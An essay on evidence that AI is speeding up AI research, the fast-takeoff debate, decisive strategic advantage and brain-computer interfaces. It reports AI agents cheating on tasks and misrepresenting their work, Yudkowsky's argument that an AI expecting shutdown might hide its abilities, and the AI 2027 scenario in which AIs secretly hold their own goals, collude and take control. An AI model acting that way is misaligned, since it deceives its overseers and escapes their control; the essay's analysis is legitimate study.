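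The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for faster progress. The company crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

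### Could the acceleration have another cause?

AI progress had sped up once before, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time companies started using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering.

The blogger nostalgebraist thinks the same thing may have happened at Anthropic, but later. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), he points out that the 2024 acceleration was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement rose by about as much. If each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, the simplest explanation may be that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. After their speedup, OpenAI's models kept improving at a steady rate,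 with no runaway acceleration.

This is a strong objection to treating the 1.9 figure alone as a sign that AI is improving AI. As far as the public can see, METR's answer is that other factors helped start the acceleration but AI now sustains most of it. Readers can accept this answer if they trust METR's judgement of the hidden evidence. Otherwise, they are left with similar breaks in two similar graphs, and AI research agents can explain only the later break.

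Anthropic's Mythos models were larger than its earlier Opus models, so a one-time gain from their size might look like faster progress. dprkay (2026), a commenter on the same forum, tried to separate the two effects in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data fit well with a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, but not with a jump alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, likewise thinks a jump at Mythos could explain the results for the public models, but not for the unreleased ones that METR included. Including those models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

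Many observers had expected a much smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

Later in November, OpenAI published evidence of a different kind. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is

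$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that this simple number tracks the source of most of a model's intelligence, and that companies should use it to agree on when to slow down.

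*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, where lower is better. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 to 40 and then to 47 percent across these models. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, which correspond to a probability of about 50 percent. He also thinks AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

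Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) fits two straight lines to the loss scores of 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026, then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. The Swedish technology site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of between four and ten times.

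Much of the seven-fold acceleration, which is far larger than Anthropic's 1.9, may come from how slow the earlier period was. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, loss fell by 0.08, which at 0.022 a year would have taken more than three and a half years, so OpenAI's pretraining can hardly have improved by this measure for much of the time between GPT-4 and early 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power to exploit. OpenAI's president had described a model of about March 2026, code-named Spud, in much the same terms. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any rival explanation has to be more convincing.

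The trend in loss changed in early 2026, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores nor METR's shows a break then. Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra tokens of reasoning. They hypothesize that OpenAI could have raised its scores mainly through better reasoning before 2026 and through better pretraining since, with the total rising steadily throughout.

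Anthropic's own record supports the idea that loss and capability scores don't always improve together. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. Techkoll reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic raised capability scores a great deal but hardly changed the loss. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's.

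The two companies' losses aren't directly comparable because they were measured on different text. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that even on the same text, Anthropic's models would have an advantage, because Anthropic splits words into more tokens and each token is easier to predict.

Anthropic's clearest break from trend is in benchmark scores in late 2025, while OpenAI's is in loss in early 2026. If AI were broadly speeding up research at both companies, one might expect both measures to depart from their trends at both companies at around the same time. The pattern looks more like each company solving a particular problem, although AI may have helped.

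### How well does AI do research on its own?

Benchmarks and loss both measure success on tasks with clear answers, but research questions often have none. Chan and colleagues point out that AI that does well on benchmarks doesn't always make people more productive. But they also report that AI working without human help has found better solutions to one AI safety research problem than human experts did. In another early test, an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

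AI still sometimes disobeys instructions, cheats on tasks and misrepresents its work, and it can't complete some tasks, so people have to step in. Misrepresented results would be a serious weakness in a system meant to improve itself, because each round of improvement depends on knowing which changes worked.

OpenAI has run into these limits in its own research, where GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. These limits are consistent with METR's estimate, because researchers who do the choosing and checking themselves can still work much faster with an assistant that would fail alone. But they suggest that the current acceleration still depends heavily on people, and that AI cannot yet improve AI without them.

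### A burst or the start of an explosion?

An explosion would begin with a modest acceleration like the one METR measured, but a one-off gain with no further acceleration would look the same at first. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) tries to work out how much the evidence favours an explosion by following the loop in which better AI adds research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

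He thinks METR's findings are most informative about the step from better AI to more research labour. Labour seems to have grown a lot during only about two years' worth of progress on the index, so this step is much stronger than he had believed. He learned less about how far labour can replace experiments. The pace of progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. But chips could still cap progress at several times today's pace. Some progress in late 2025 apparently came more easily than expected, which is weak evidence of higher returns to research effort.

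Davidson concludes that automated AI research is closer than he thought and an explosion somewhat more likely, though it "could still go either way". That seems about right, though slightly too strong if nostalgebraist is correct about Anthropic's reasoning training. Chan and colleagues similarly think productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

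Another year of measurements should help show whether AI's contribution to research is compounding. Anthropic's version of the index is rising by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before October 2025. If a one-off improvement in training caused the change, the rate should stay near 29 or fall back. If AI's help is compounding, the rate should keep climbing, and a second doubling would take it to nearly 60. A steady 29 would be harder to interpret. Cotra argues that AI has to contribute more and more labour just to hold a faster pace as ideas get harder to find, so the rate could stay level even if the feedback loop were growing, but not strongly enough to accelerate progress.

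Telling these paths apart will take time, since METR's interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8 after a full year of data. It may also get harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming more difficult to measure as they improve.

Companies could help by publishing the computing power used for each point on their loss curves. A steep fall in loss at constant computing power would suggest better ideas, while a fall that tracks bigger training runs would support gw's account. Chan and colleagues also want companies to report what share of research contributions comes from AI and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Analysts could use those figures to update the rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, which was below the level needed for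 a self-sustaining acceleration.

Tasks that a computer can't easily grade would be another useful test. Epoch AI found that the 2024 acceleration didn't extend to WeirdML, a set of unfamiliar machine-learning problems that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. It suggested that companies hadn't trained their models for such conditions. If AI is now improving research in general, scores on unfamiliar problems should start rising faster too. If only the well-specified benchmarks speed up, the gain probably comes from better training on that kind of task, and people will have to keep doing the others.

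## Why do experts disagree about a sudden and decisive shift?

Experts who agree about how much AI speeds up AI research can still expect very different futures. One may think that a leap in AI ability at a single company would transform the world within months, while another thinks that laws, factories and habits would delay most of the effects for decades. They may also disagree about whether the company with the best AI could overpower everyone else. Experts were arguing about these questions long before there was any speedup to measure.

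### Does a slightly worse version come first?

Yudkowsky expects AI to cross a threshold beyond which its abilities grow explosively, and he compares this to a nuclear reactor. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If a pile of uranium starts with 1,000 neutrons, then after *n* generations it has

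$$N_n = 1000\,k^n$$

In a nuclear pile, *k* is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Suppose two almost identical piles each start with 1,000 neutrons. After 10,000 generations, the reaction has died out in the pile where *k* is 0.999, but the pile where *k* is 1.001 has about 22 million neutrons. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI has a similar threshold, so a mediocre self-improver might become a great one within a month, or even an hour.

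Yudkowsky's main evidence that intelligence can jump is human evolution. As Astral Codex Ten explains his argument, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first quadrupling changed little about what the animals could do, while the second eventually led to nuclear weapons and spaceships. Evolution had only a modest number of new genes to work with, so he infers that a fairly small design change can make a mind vastly more general.

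Christiano answers that evolution did not select for engineering ability. A chimpanzee that was slightly better at science would have had no more offspring than the others, so natural selection did not favor improvements that may have been easy to make. But AI companies want useful AI, and if a simple change would make their product ten times better, they will probably make it early. Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales leap from almost nothing to millions, but only because the company had neglected something obvious.

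Christiano's second argument is economic. If a company could spend a certain sum on an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier someone could probably have spent half as much on a merely very powerful AI and made enormous profits. He therefore expects AI to be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, he guessed that once AI's output matched people's, its impact would take about a year to double, rather than weeks. Later doublings could come faster. He still gave about a one-third chance of a fast take-off.

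Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors but doubts that they will matter much. He says a precursor with 95 percent of the technology may have less than 10 percent of the effect. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also argues that the world might overlook a powerful precursor, either because regulators keep useful AI off the market for years or because an AI that expects people to shut it down has a reason to hide its abilities until it no longer needs to.

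I think Christiano is more convincing about chimpanzees, but his reply shows only that companies will look for general ability, not that they will find it in small steps. Differences between people are a harder case for him. The mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of about the usual size, yet he was far better at science than most people. Christiano admits that his reply is weaker here, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical skill in humans than in chimpanzees.

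### How often does technology jump?

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that most innovation consists of many small discoveries, with a few bigger ones now and then. A team that makes many small discoveries can't easily leave its rivals behind, because they are making them too. So he expects rapid change once AI can replace most workers, but spread across the world's companies rather than concentrated in one system.

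Hanson still expects a major economic change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his prediction of a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which the world economy may double every few months. He expected this sometime in the next few centuries and thought human-level AI was at least a century away. That estimate now looks much too late, but his argument about small innovations doesn't depend on it.

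Hanson also proposed a test: if a few huge breakthroughs drove machine learning, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of its citations. In most fields, the distribution of citations follows nearly the same curve once you divide each paper's count by the field's average, and Hanson expected machine learning to be no different. He later noticed a weakness in the test. Researchers might cite a field's best paper just as often because it is the best, whether it is slightly better than the second or a thousand times better.

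Even if every discovery is small, the result can still jump. Many separate advances went into the first atomic bomb, and none of them alone produced a nuclear explosion. When physicists put them together, the yield went from nothing to about 20 kilotons. Whether an event looks sudden depends a great deal on what one measures:

| Event | What changed suddenly | What changed gradually |
|---|---|---|
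| Human evolution | Control over the environment | Number of neurons |
| The atomic bomb | Explosive yield | Knowledge of nuclear physics |
| AlphaGo | Strength against the best Go players | The methods it combined |
| The Industrial Revolution | Way of life, on the scale of all human history | British output from year to year |

Yudkowsky favours the first three examples, along with the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Christiano prefers the Industrial Revolution, ships, computers and chess programs, all of which advanced fairly steadily. Alexander calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis", since each side can always answer with another example.

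When DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go better than any human, Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence against Hanson's view. Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change your estimate of how often large earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be better evidence. Christiano argued that a large, well-funded team could leap ahead in Go because few people had spent much money on Go programs. He expected this to be much harder in general AI, where everyone would already be spending heavily. Sarma and colleagues report that the biggest technology companies now invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure, so the heavy spending he expected is largely in place.

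Hanson puts the chance that a single AI will leap ahead in secret and take over at much less than 1 percent. Very large advances are rare. So are technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time. If each of these three features had a one-in-ten chance, independent of the others, the chance of all three would be one in a thousand.

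But these conditions aren't independent. An advance in general intelligence would improve abilities broadly almost by definition, and if the take-off lasted only a few months, the project wouldn't have to keep its secret for long. The probability that all of them hold could therefore be much closer to that of the large advance alone. Hanson's evidence is a good reason to start sceptical of jumps, but it can't rule one out in a technology that might improve itself.

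### A model instead of analogies

In 2023, Davidson tried to move beyond analogies by modeling how long the smooth progress that Christiano expected would take. He first estimated the effective compute needed to train an AI that could do every job. His median was 10<sup>35</sup> calculations, compared with about 10<sup>24</sup> for GPT-4. He then estimated how much less compute would be enough to train an AI that could do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value.

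His estimates of this gap ran from a factor of 10 to a factor of a billion, with about 10,000 the most likely, but the evidence was thin. Differences in brain size between people suggest a factor of less than ten. GPT-4 had used about a hundred times as much effective compute as GPT-3, and that improvement seemed smaller than the step from doing a fifth of all jobs to doing all of them, which suggests a factor of more than a hundred. At the tenfold yearly growth he expected at first, a gap of 10,000 would take four years to cross. After he accounted for extra investment and help from AI, his median was about three years.

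Davidson also gave a simple calculation for what would happen after AGI. He supposed that 20,000 researchers now take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, which is 40,000 years of work. He expected the easy ideas to be gone by the time AGI arrives, so he assumed a doubling would then take a hundred times as much work, or 4 million years. A company that used 10<sup>32</sup> calculations to train its AGI over four months could then run about 100 million copies on a tenth of the same chips. If the copies worked together as well as people do, they would finish the first doubling within a month. Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow AGI in one to twelve months, which would be a fast take-off.

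The model's dates now look too late. Davidson expected investors to recognize AI's potential around 2034 and AGI to arrive in about 2043. He had built on Cotra's 2020 forecast, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) found that her premises were impressively accurate but her conclusion was about twenty years too late. Cotra and Davidson were both close on spending and the price of computing, but algorithms improved by about 200 percent a year, much faster than they assumed.

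The three-year estimate is still untested, because people disagree about whether AI can yet do 20 percent of jobs. If the gap is as wide as Davidson thought, faster algorithms would close it sooner. But his model mostly assumes away Yudkowsky's main worry, that someone will discover a new kind of AI for which these compute estimates no longer matter.

### Sudden in the laboratory, slow in the world

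Economists and computer scientists who expect slow change often accept that AI will improve quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, calling all three "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects. They reject the habit of treating AI like a separate species. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan puts AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

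The best argument against a sudden shift is that a technology has to pass through several stages before it changes society. Someone invents it, companies turn it into products, and then people reorganise their work around those products. Better AI may speed up the first two stages a great deal without speeding up the third much. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

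Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine, where clinical trials take years however quickly AI can design a drug. They don't regard that delay as fixed, and ask whether computer simulation or better regulation could shorten it. But hospitals, regulators and patients would have to accept those changes, and a superintelligence in a data centre couldn't bring them about through intelligence alone.

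Someone can consistently expect both a fast take-off and slow economic change. An AI company might go from AGI to superintelligence in a year while most hospitals, courts and building sites carried on much as before. Steady progress in AI can also lead to sudden economic change, because it may barely affect economic output until AI becomes a large part of the economy, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrated. Sarma and colleagues therefore treat people who doubt that AI will transform the economy quickly as a separate camp, whose members may expect AGI very early or very late.

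Narayanan says the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity comes along, perhaps because AI starts improving itself. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He and Yudkowsky could almost agree on this point, since Yudkowsky also expects regulation and bureaucracy to keep AI from doing much for economic growth. Yudkowsky has even suggested that the world could end before ordinary drivers can buy self-driving cars.

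Experts disagree about what happens when an AI doesn't ask for permission. A drug company must wait for regulators if it wants to sell its drug legally, but an AI could break into computer networks or build a weapon without anyone's approval. Institutions are therefore a much better reason to expect slow benefits than slow harm. These institutions could still limit the harm if people used the time to strengthen their defences, which is why Kapoor and colleagues call for more work on society's resilience.

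Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, say it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. That seems right for planning, because someone who averages the two might prepare for a moderately fast change in 2040, which neither side expects.

### Would a fast take-off be decisive?

President Trump said at the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*). In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made a more careful version of this argument by comparing the length of the take-off with the usual delay between competitors. If a take-off lasts a few days and the second project is months behind, the first will complete its take-off before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together, and none will have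 an overwhelming lead.

A take-off of about a year is less clear. Suppose that company A is four months ahead of company B, and that A's AI reaches a level at which it makes research ten times as fast. B needs another four months to reach that level. In that time, A makes

$$10 \times 4 = 40 \text{ months}$$

of progress at the old pace. Forty months before December 2026, the best public AI was GPT-4. B would therefore be facing an AI about as far ahead of its own as today's best models are ahead of GPT-4, if progress had been steady in between.

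Once B's research also speeds up tenfold, A's lead stops growing. The lead still equals forty months of progress at the old pace, but B will reach A's present position in only four months. The lead would keep growing if A's research continued to accelerate, and it would shrink if A ran into a limit. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, A would therefore have to use its lead within those four months, for example by disabling B's computers or persuading a government to shut B down.

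B might also steal A's AI. Suppose it copies the model's weights, the numbers that store everything the model has learned, on the day A's research speeds up. B has half as many chips for research as A, so it goes only five times as fast as before. After four months, A has made forty months of progress and B twenty, so the gap is twenty months instead of forty. B is still behind because it can't copy A's data centres. A second theft could close the gap again.

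*AI 2027* includes a theft like this. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that China steals the leading American company's model in the scenario and stays only a few months behind. The take-off is fast, but neither country wins. In the ending where they keep racing, both countries' AIs secretly have goals of their own and make a deal with each other, and people lose control to them. The scenario is fictional, but it illustrates how a take-off could be decisive for AI over humanity without being decisive for one country over another.

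Companies can also catch up without stealing. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and guess at rivals' methods from their products. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic got its big improvement from reasoning training about a year after OpenAI did, Anthropic stayed competitive despite being late with an important method. But AI was advancing at an ordinary pace then. During a fast take-off, a company might have only a few months to work out what its rival had done.

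The physical world limits what a leader can do with its lead. Alexander sums up the sceptics' case by imagining a time traveller who brings the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. Even with everyone's help, the Romans would need centuries to develop the coal, oil, steel, aluminium and microchip industries before they could build the plane. A superintelligence might shorten this by designing robots that build better robots, or by engineering microbes to do the work, but nobody knows by how much. Even in *AI 2027*, the AIs spend more than two years after becoming superintelligent building up industry and making sure they can survive without people.

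A leader may also hesitate to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Bostrom replies that governments hold back because they fear losses, doubt their own plans and have to answer to many people. He argues that an AI might have none of these reasons. This argument is strongest for an AI that acts for itself. A company or government that controlled a superintelligence would still have divided leadership and worried citizens.

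A fast take-off seems likely to give someone a large lead, but it also seems quite likely that several rivals would be close enough behind in calendar time to respond. I think such a lead would be decisive only if it let the leader act quickly without building much new industry. Cyberattacks are the most obvious possibility.

### What have 2025 and 2026 settled?

The cleanest test of the Yudkowsky–Christiano debate was a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. Christiano gave less than an 8 percent chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky more than 16 percent. They worked out in advance how much the result should matter. If AI succeeded, someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky's view twice as much, because

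$$\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 2$$

If it failed, Christiano would gain much less, since 0.92 divided by 0.84 is only about 1.1.

*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that in July 2025 OpenAI announced an experimental model had reached gold-medal level under the same time limits as the students, without tools or the internet. Some people questioned whether this met the exact terms of the bet, but Yudkowsky won on the substance. The result shows Christiano underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about thresholds, because smooth but rapid progress could have produced the same result.

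Christiano predicted what the world would look like before AGI better than Yudkowsky did. In 2021 he expected coding assistants to improve gradually and AI to attract enormous investment and revenue, and both have happened. He imagined trillions of dollars in spending, which Yudkowsky thought his own view more or less ruled out. So far, Yudkowsky has been right that none of this would do much for world economic growth.

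Some evidence on self-improvement also favors Christiano's view. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI has contributed moderately to AI research for some months, possibly since late 2025. If so, the mediocre stage has already lasted much longer than the month or hour that Yudkowsky proposed. A sudden jump could still come, since Yudkowsky mainly expected it once AI could do the research by itself.

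Christiano's measure of a slow take-off is becoming hard to satisfy. If AI makes world output double within a single year for the first time in 2029, a slow take-off would require output to have already doubled over the four years from 2025 to 2028. With growth of about 3 percent in each of the first two years, the world economy would have to grow by about 37 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Anyone who expects growth to explode that early should therefore expect a fast take-off by Christiano's measure, even if AI itself improves without any sudden jumps.

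The normal-technology camp has moved closer to the others on AI's capabilities, but not on their consequences. Kapoor and colleagues now plan to measure progress towards AI that improves itself. They still see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Chan and colleagues reported that an automated system had earlier got a paper through review at a workshop, but workshops may have lower standards. If the next few generations of AI pass Kapoor and colleagues' tests, one of the main technical reasons for doubting a fast take-off will be gone.

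The claim about institutions will take longer to test, because companies and governments have had little time to reorganise around the AI of 2026. No one has yet tried to use a lead in AI to gain control over rivals, so the argument about decisive advantage still rests on examples like the atomic bomb, which a superintelligence may not resemble.

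## How far has the merging of brains and machines got?

A few dozen paralysed people have used a brain-computer interface (BCI) to type, speak or move a cursor. In each case the device restored part of an ability the person had lost to injury or disease. Nobody has yet shown that a BCI can help a healthy person think better, and nobody has copied even a worm's brain into a computer accurately enough to show that the copy works.

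### From nerve cells to words

Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, send one another brief electrical pulses called spikes. An electrode close to a neuron picks up a small change in voltage with each spike. A BCI measures these changes many times a second, and software called a decoder uses them to work out what the person is trying to do. Researchers train the decoder on recordings made while the person attempts particular movements or sentences.

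The best evidence comes from one man, Casey Harrell. He has ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, and it had made speaking very difficult for him, according to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026). *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When Harrell tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which English speech sound he is attempting. A language model then finds the most likely words in a vocabulary of 125,000, and a synthetic version of his old voice can read them aloud.

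Over nearly two years, Harrell used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He averaged 56 words a minute, a little over a third of normal conversational speed. In tests where he tried to read sentences aloud from a screen, the decoder got more than 99 percent of the words right at 31 words a minute. When he mouthed them silently, which he found less tiring, it got 96.5 percent right at 50 words a minute.

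Everyday use was harder. Of 183,060 sentences, 53 percent came out exactly right and Harrell corrected another 13 percent. He rated 26 percent as mostly right, which leaves about 8 percent wrong. Small error rates add up over a sentence. His sentences averaged nearly eleven words, and if each word has an independent 96.5 percent chance of being right, only 68 percent of sentences that long come out perfect. Harrell also marked strictly, and didn't count a sentence as exactly right if even one plural was wrong.

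This implant picks up the commands that Harrell's brain sends to his lips and tongue. It doesn't pick up his opinions or memories, and he has to try to say a word before the decoder can identify it. Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company, is also testing a speech implant. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that it works from speech a patient only imagines, but the company hasn't yet published peer-reviewed data.

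For cursors, researchers usually measure performance in bits per second. On a grid of *N* targets, a common formula is

$$B = \frac{(c-w)\,\log_2(N-1)}{t}$$

where the person makes *c* correct and *w* wrong selections in *t* seconds. Harrell, who can also move a cursor by imagining hand movements, reached 2.90 bits per second. On a grid of 65 targets, each correct selection is worth 6 bits, so that speed would mean 29 selections a minute without a mistake.

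Neuralink says that some of its users are much faster. It says able-bodied people using a mouse reach 8 to 10 bits per second, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that one participant passed 10 within his first week. If these figures hold up, an implant can now be as fast as a mouse. However, they are the company's own figures for some of its best users, and its test may differ from Harrell's.

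Sending signals into the brain is much less advanced than reading signals from it. Research groups have long relied on the Utah array, a small bed of needle-shaped electrodes. According to *Finite element model predicts micromotion-induced strain profiles*, they use it mainly to read brain signals and have only recently begun to stimulate the brain with it to restore sensation.

One of the more impressive recent results comes from Science Corporation's PRIMA implant, which sits under the retina and stimulates surviving cells there, using images that a pair of glasses projects in near-infrared light. *A brain implant is not a product until it lasts* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) examines the company's three-year results. Of 38 people with the implant, the company assessed the vision of 18, and 14 of those could read at least 15 more letters on an eye chart. That is 78 percent of the people it assessed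 but only 37 percent of everyone who got the implant, and nobody outside the company knows how the other 20 would have done. Neuralink wants to bypass the eye and stimulate the brain directly, but its *Clinical Trials* page still lists its human vision trial as "upcoming".

Stimulating the brain to produce sight or touch is easier than stimulating it to convey knowledge, because scientists know roughly which part of the brain handles each part of the visual field or the hand. Nobody knows which neurons to stimulate to give someone the answer to an equation.

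### What each route costs the body

An electrode in the cortex can tell neurons apart only within about 50 micrometres, less than the width of a typical hair. *Emerging Penetrating Neural Electrodes* explains that recording more neurons therefore takes more electrodes, which push more brain tissue aside. Most of their volume is supports and wiring. The brain also moves slightly against the implant, which strains the tissue and can worsen the scarring that weakens the signal. Devices that stay further away do less damage but pick up the blended activity of many cells.

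| Route | What it reads or writes | What it does to the body | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the cortex (Neuralink, Paradromics) | Reads individual neurons and can stimulate those nearby | Surgeons open the skull and electrodes pierce the brain | Years of use in people |
| Electrodes on the cortex (Precision) | Reads the combined activity of many neurons | Surgeons open the skull but needn't pierce the brain | Years of home use by a few people |
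| Electrodes in a blood vessel (Synchron) | Reads combined activity through the vessel wall | Doctors leave a stent in a vein | A year of signals from five people |
| Ultrasound and added proteins (Merge Labs) | Would read, and perhaps change, activity across much of the brain | Probably gene therapy, plus a device on or outside the brain's covering | No working product |
| Nanoparticles and a magnetic cap (Subsense) | Would read and stimulate chosen areas | Particles travel into the brain through the nose | Early experiments, some on mice |

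Neuralink has put its implant into more people than anyone else using its kind of thread. In *The Merge*, Vance describes the first operation, in January 2024, when a surgeon removed a circle of Noland Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed electrode threads into his motor cortex. Some of the threads later pulled free, and about 870 of the 1,024 electrodes lost contact with the brain, according to the technology site Live in the Future. Engineers retuned the software for the remaining 150 or so, and Arbaugh's control of a computer cursor became better than before. Good decoding software can therefore make up for the loss of many electrodes. It is less clear what happens if the hardware keeps failing, since nobody has had a Neuralink implant for even three years.

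Stiffer arrays have a longer track record. *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn, 2026), a peer-reviewed study, followed Utah arrays in 14 people. Most of the arrays kept picking up intended movements, for up to 7.3 years. Paradromics, which also makes penetrating electrodes, has reported recordings lasting four years in sheep.

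In November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let it begin a pivotal trial of its brain implant, which is still experimental. A pivotal trial is the large, late-stage study a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have taken part in the company's earlier studies, up from 21 in January. Neuralink didn't say how many people the new trial would include or how long it would last.

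Electrodes on the brain's surface avoid piercing it, but they aren't clearly safer. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026), a review of the published evidence, says they carry different long-term risks. Epilepsy patients with similar electrodes have suffered infections, bleeding and leaks of the fluid around the brain. One person in Utrecht used a surface implant independently at home for almost seven years. Precision Neuroscience is working on much denser arrays of this type, but the two reports Tu found on surface arrays with 1,024 channels cover only brief use during operations.

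Doctors can implant Synchron's device, the Stentrode, without opening the skull. They thread it through the blood vessels to a large vein that runs over the top of the brain, between the two halves of the motor cortex. *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* followed five paralysed people, each with 16 channels, for a year. The signals still showed the difference between resting and trying to move, which is enough to work a kind of switch but far from enough to produce 56 words a minute.

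Blackwell (2026), in *21 People Have Brain Chips. Here's What Actually Happened to Them*, credits Synchron with no safety events among six patients over twelve months. This is good news, but six patients is very few. If a complication struck a third of all patients, the chance of seeing none in a group of six would still be

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^6 \approx 0.09$$

or about one in eleven. The same problem affects the whole field. Tu lists wound and neurological complications, problems with blood vessels, side effects of stimulation and failing materials, and concludes that the evidence doesn't justify calling any type of implant generally safe. There is also a risk peculiar to devices that work well. Someone who has got their speech back through an implant can lose it a second time.

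### What Merge Labs and Subsense have promised

Some investors are betting that none of these implants will ever suit healthy people. In January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it was joining the first funding round of a new company whose long-term mission is to bridge "biological and artificial intelligence". Merge Labs raised $252 million from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, the video-game executive Gabe Newell and others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is a co-founder of Merge Labs in a personal capacity.

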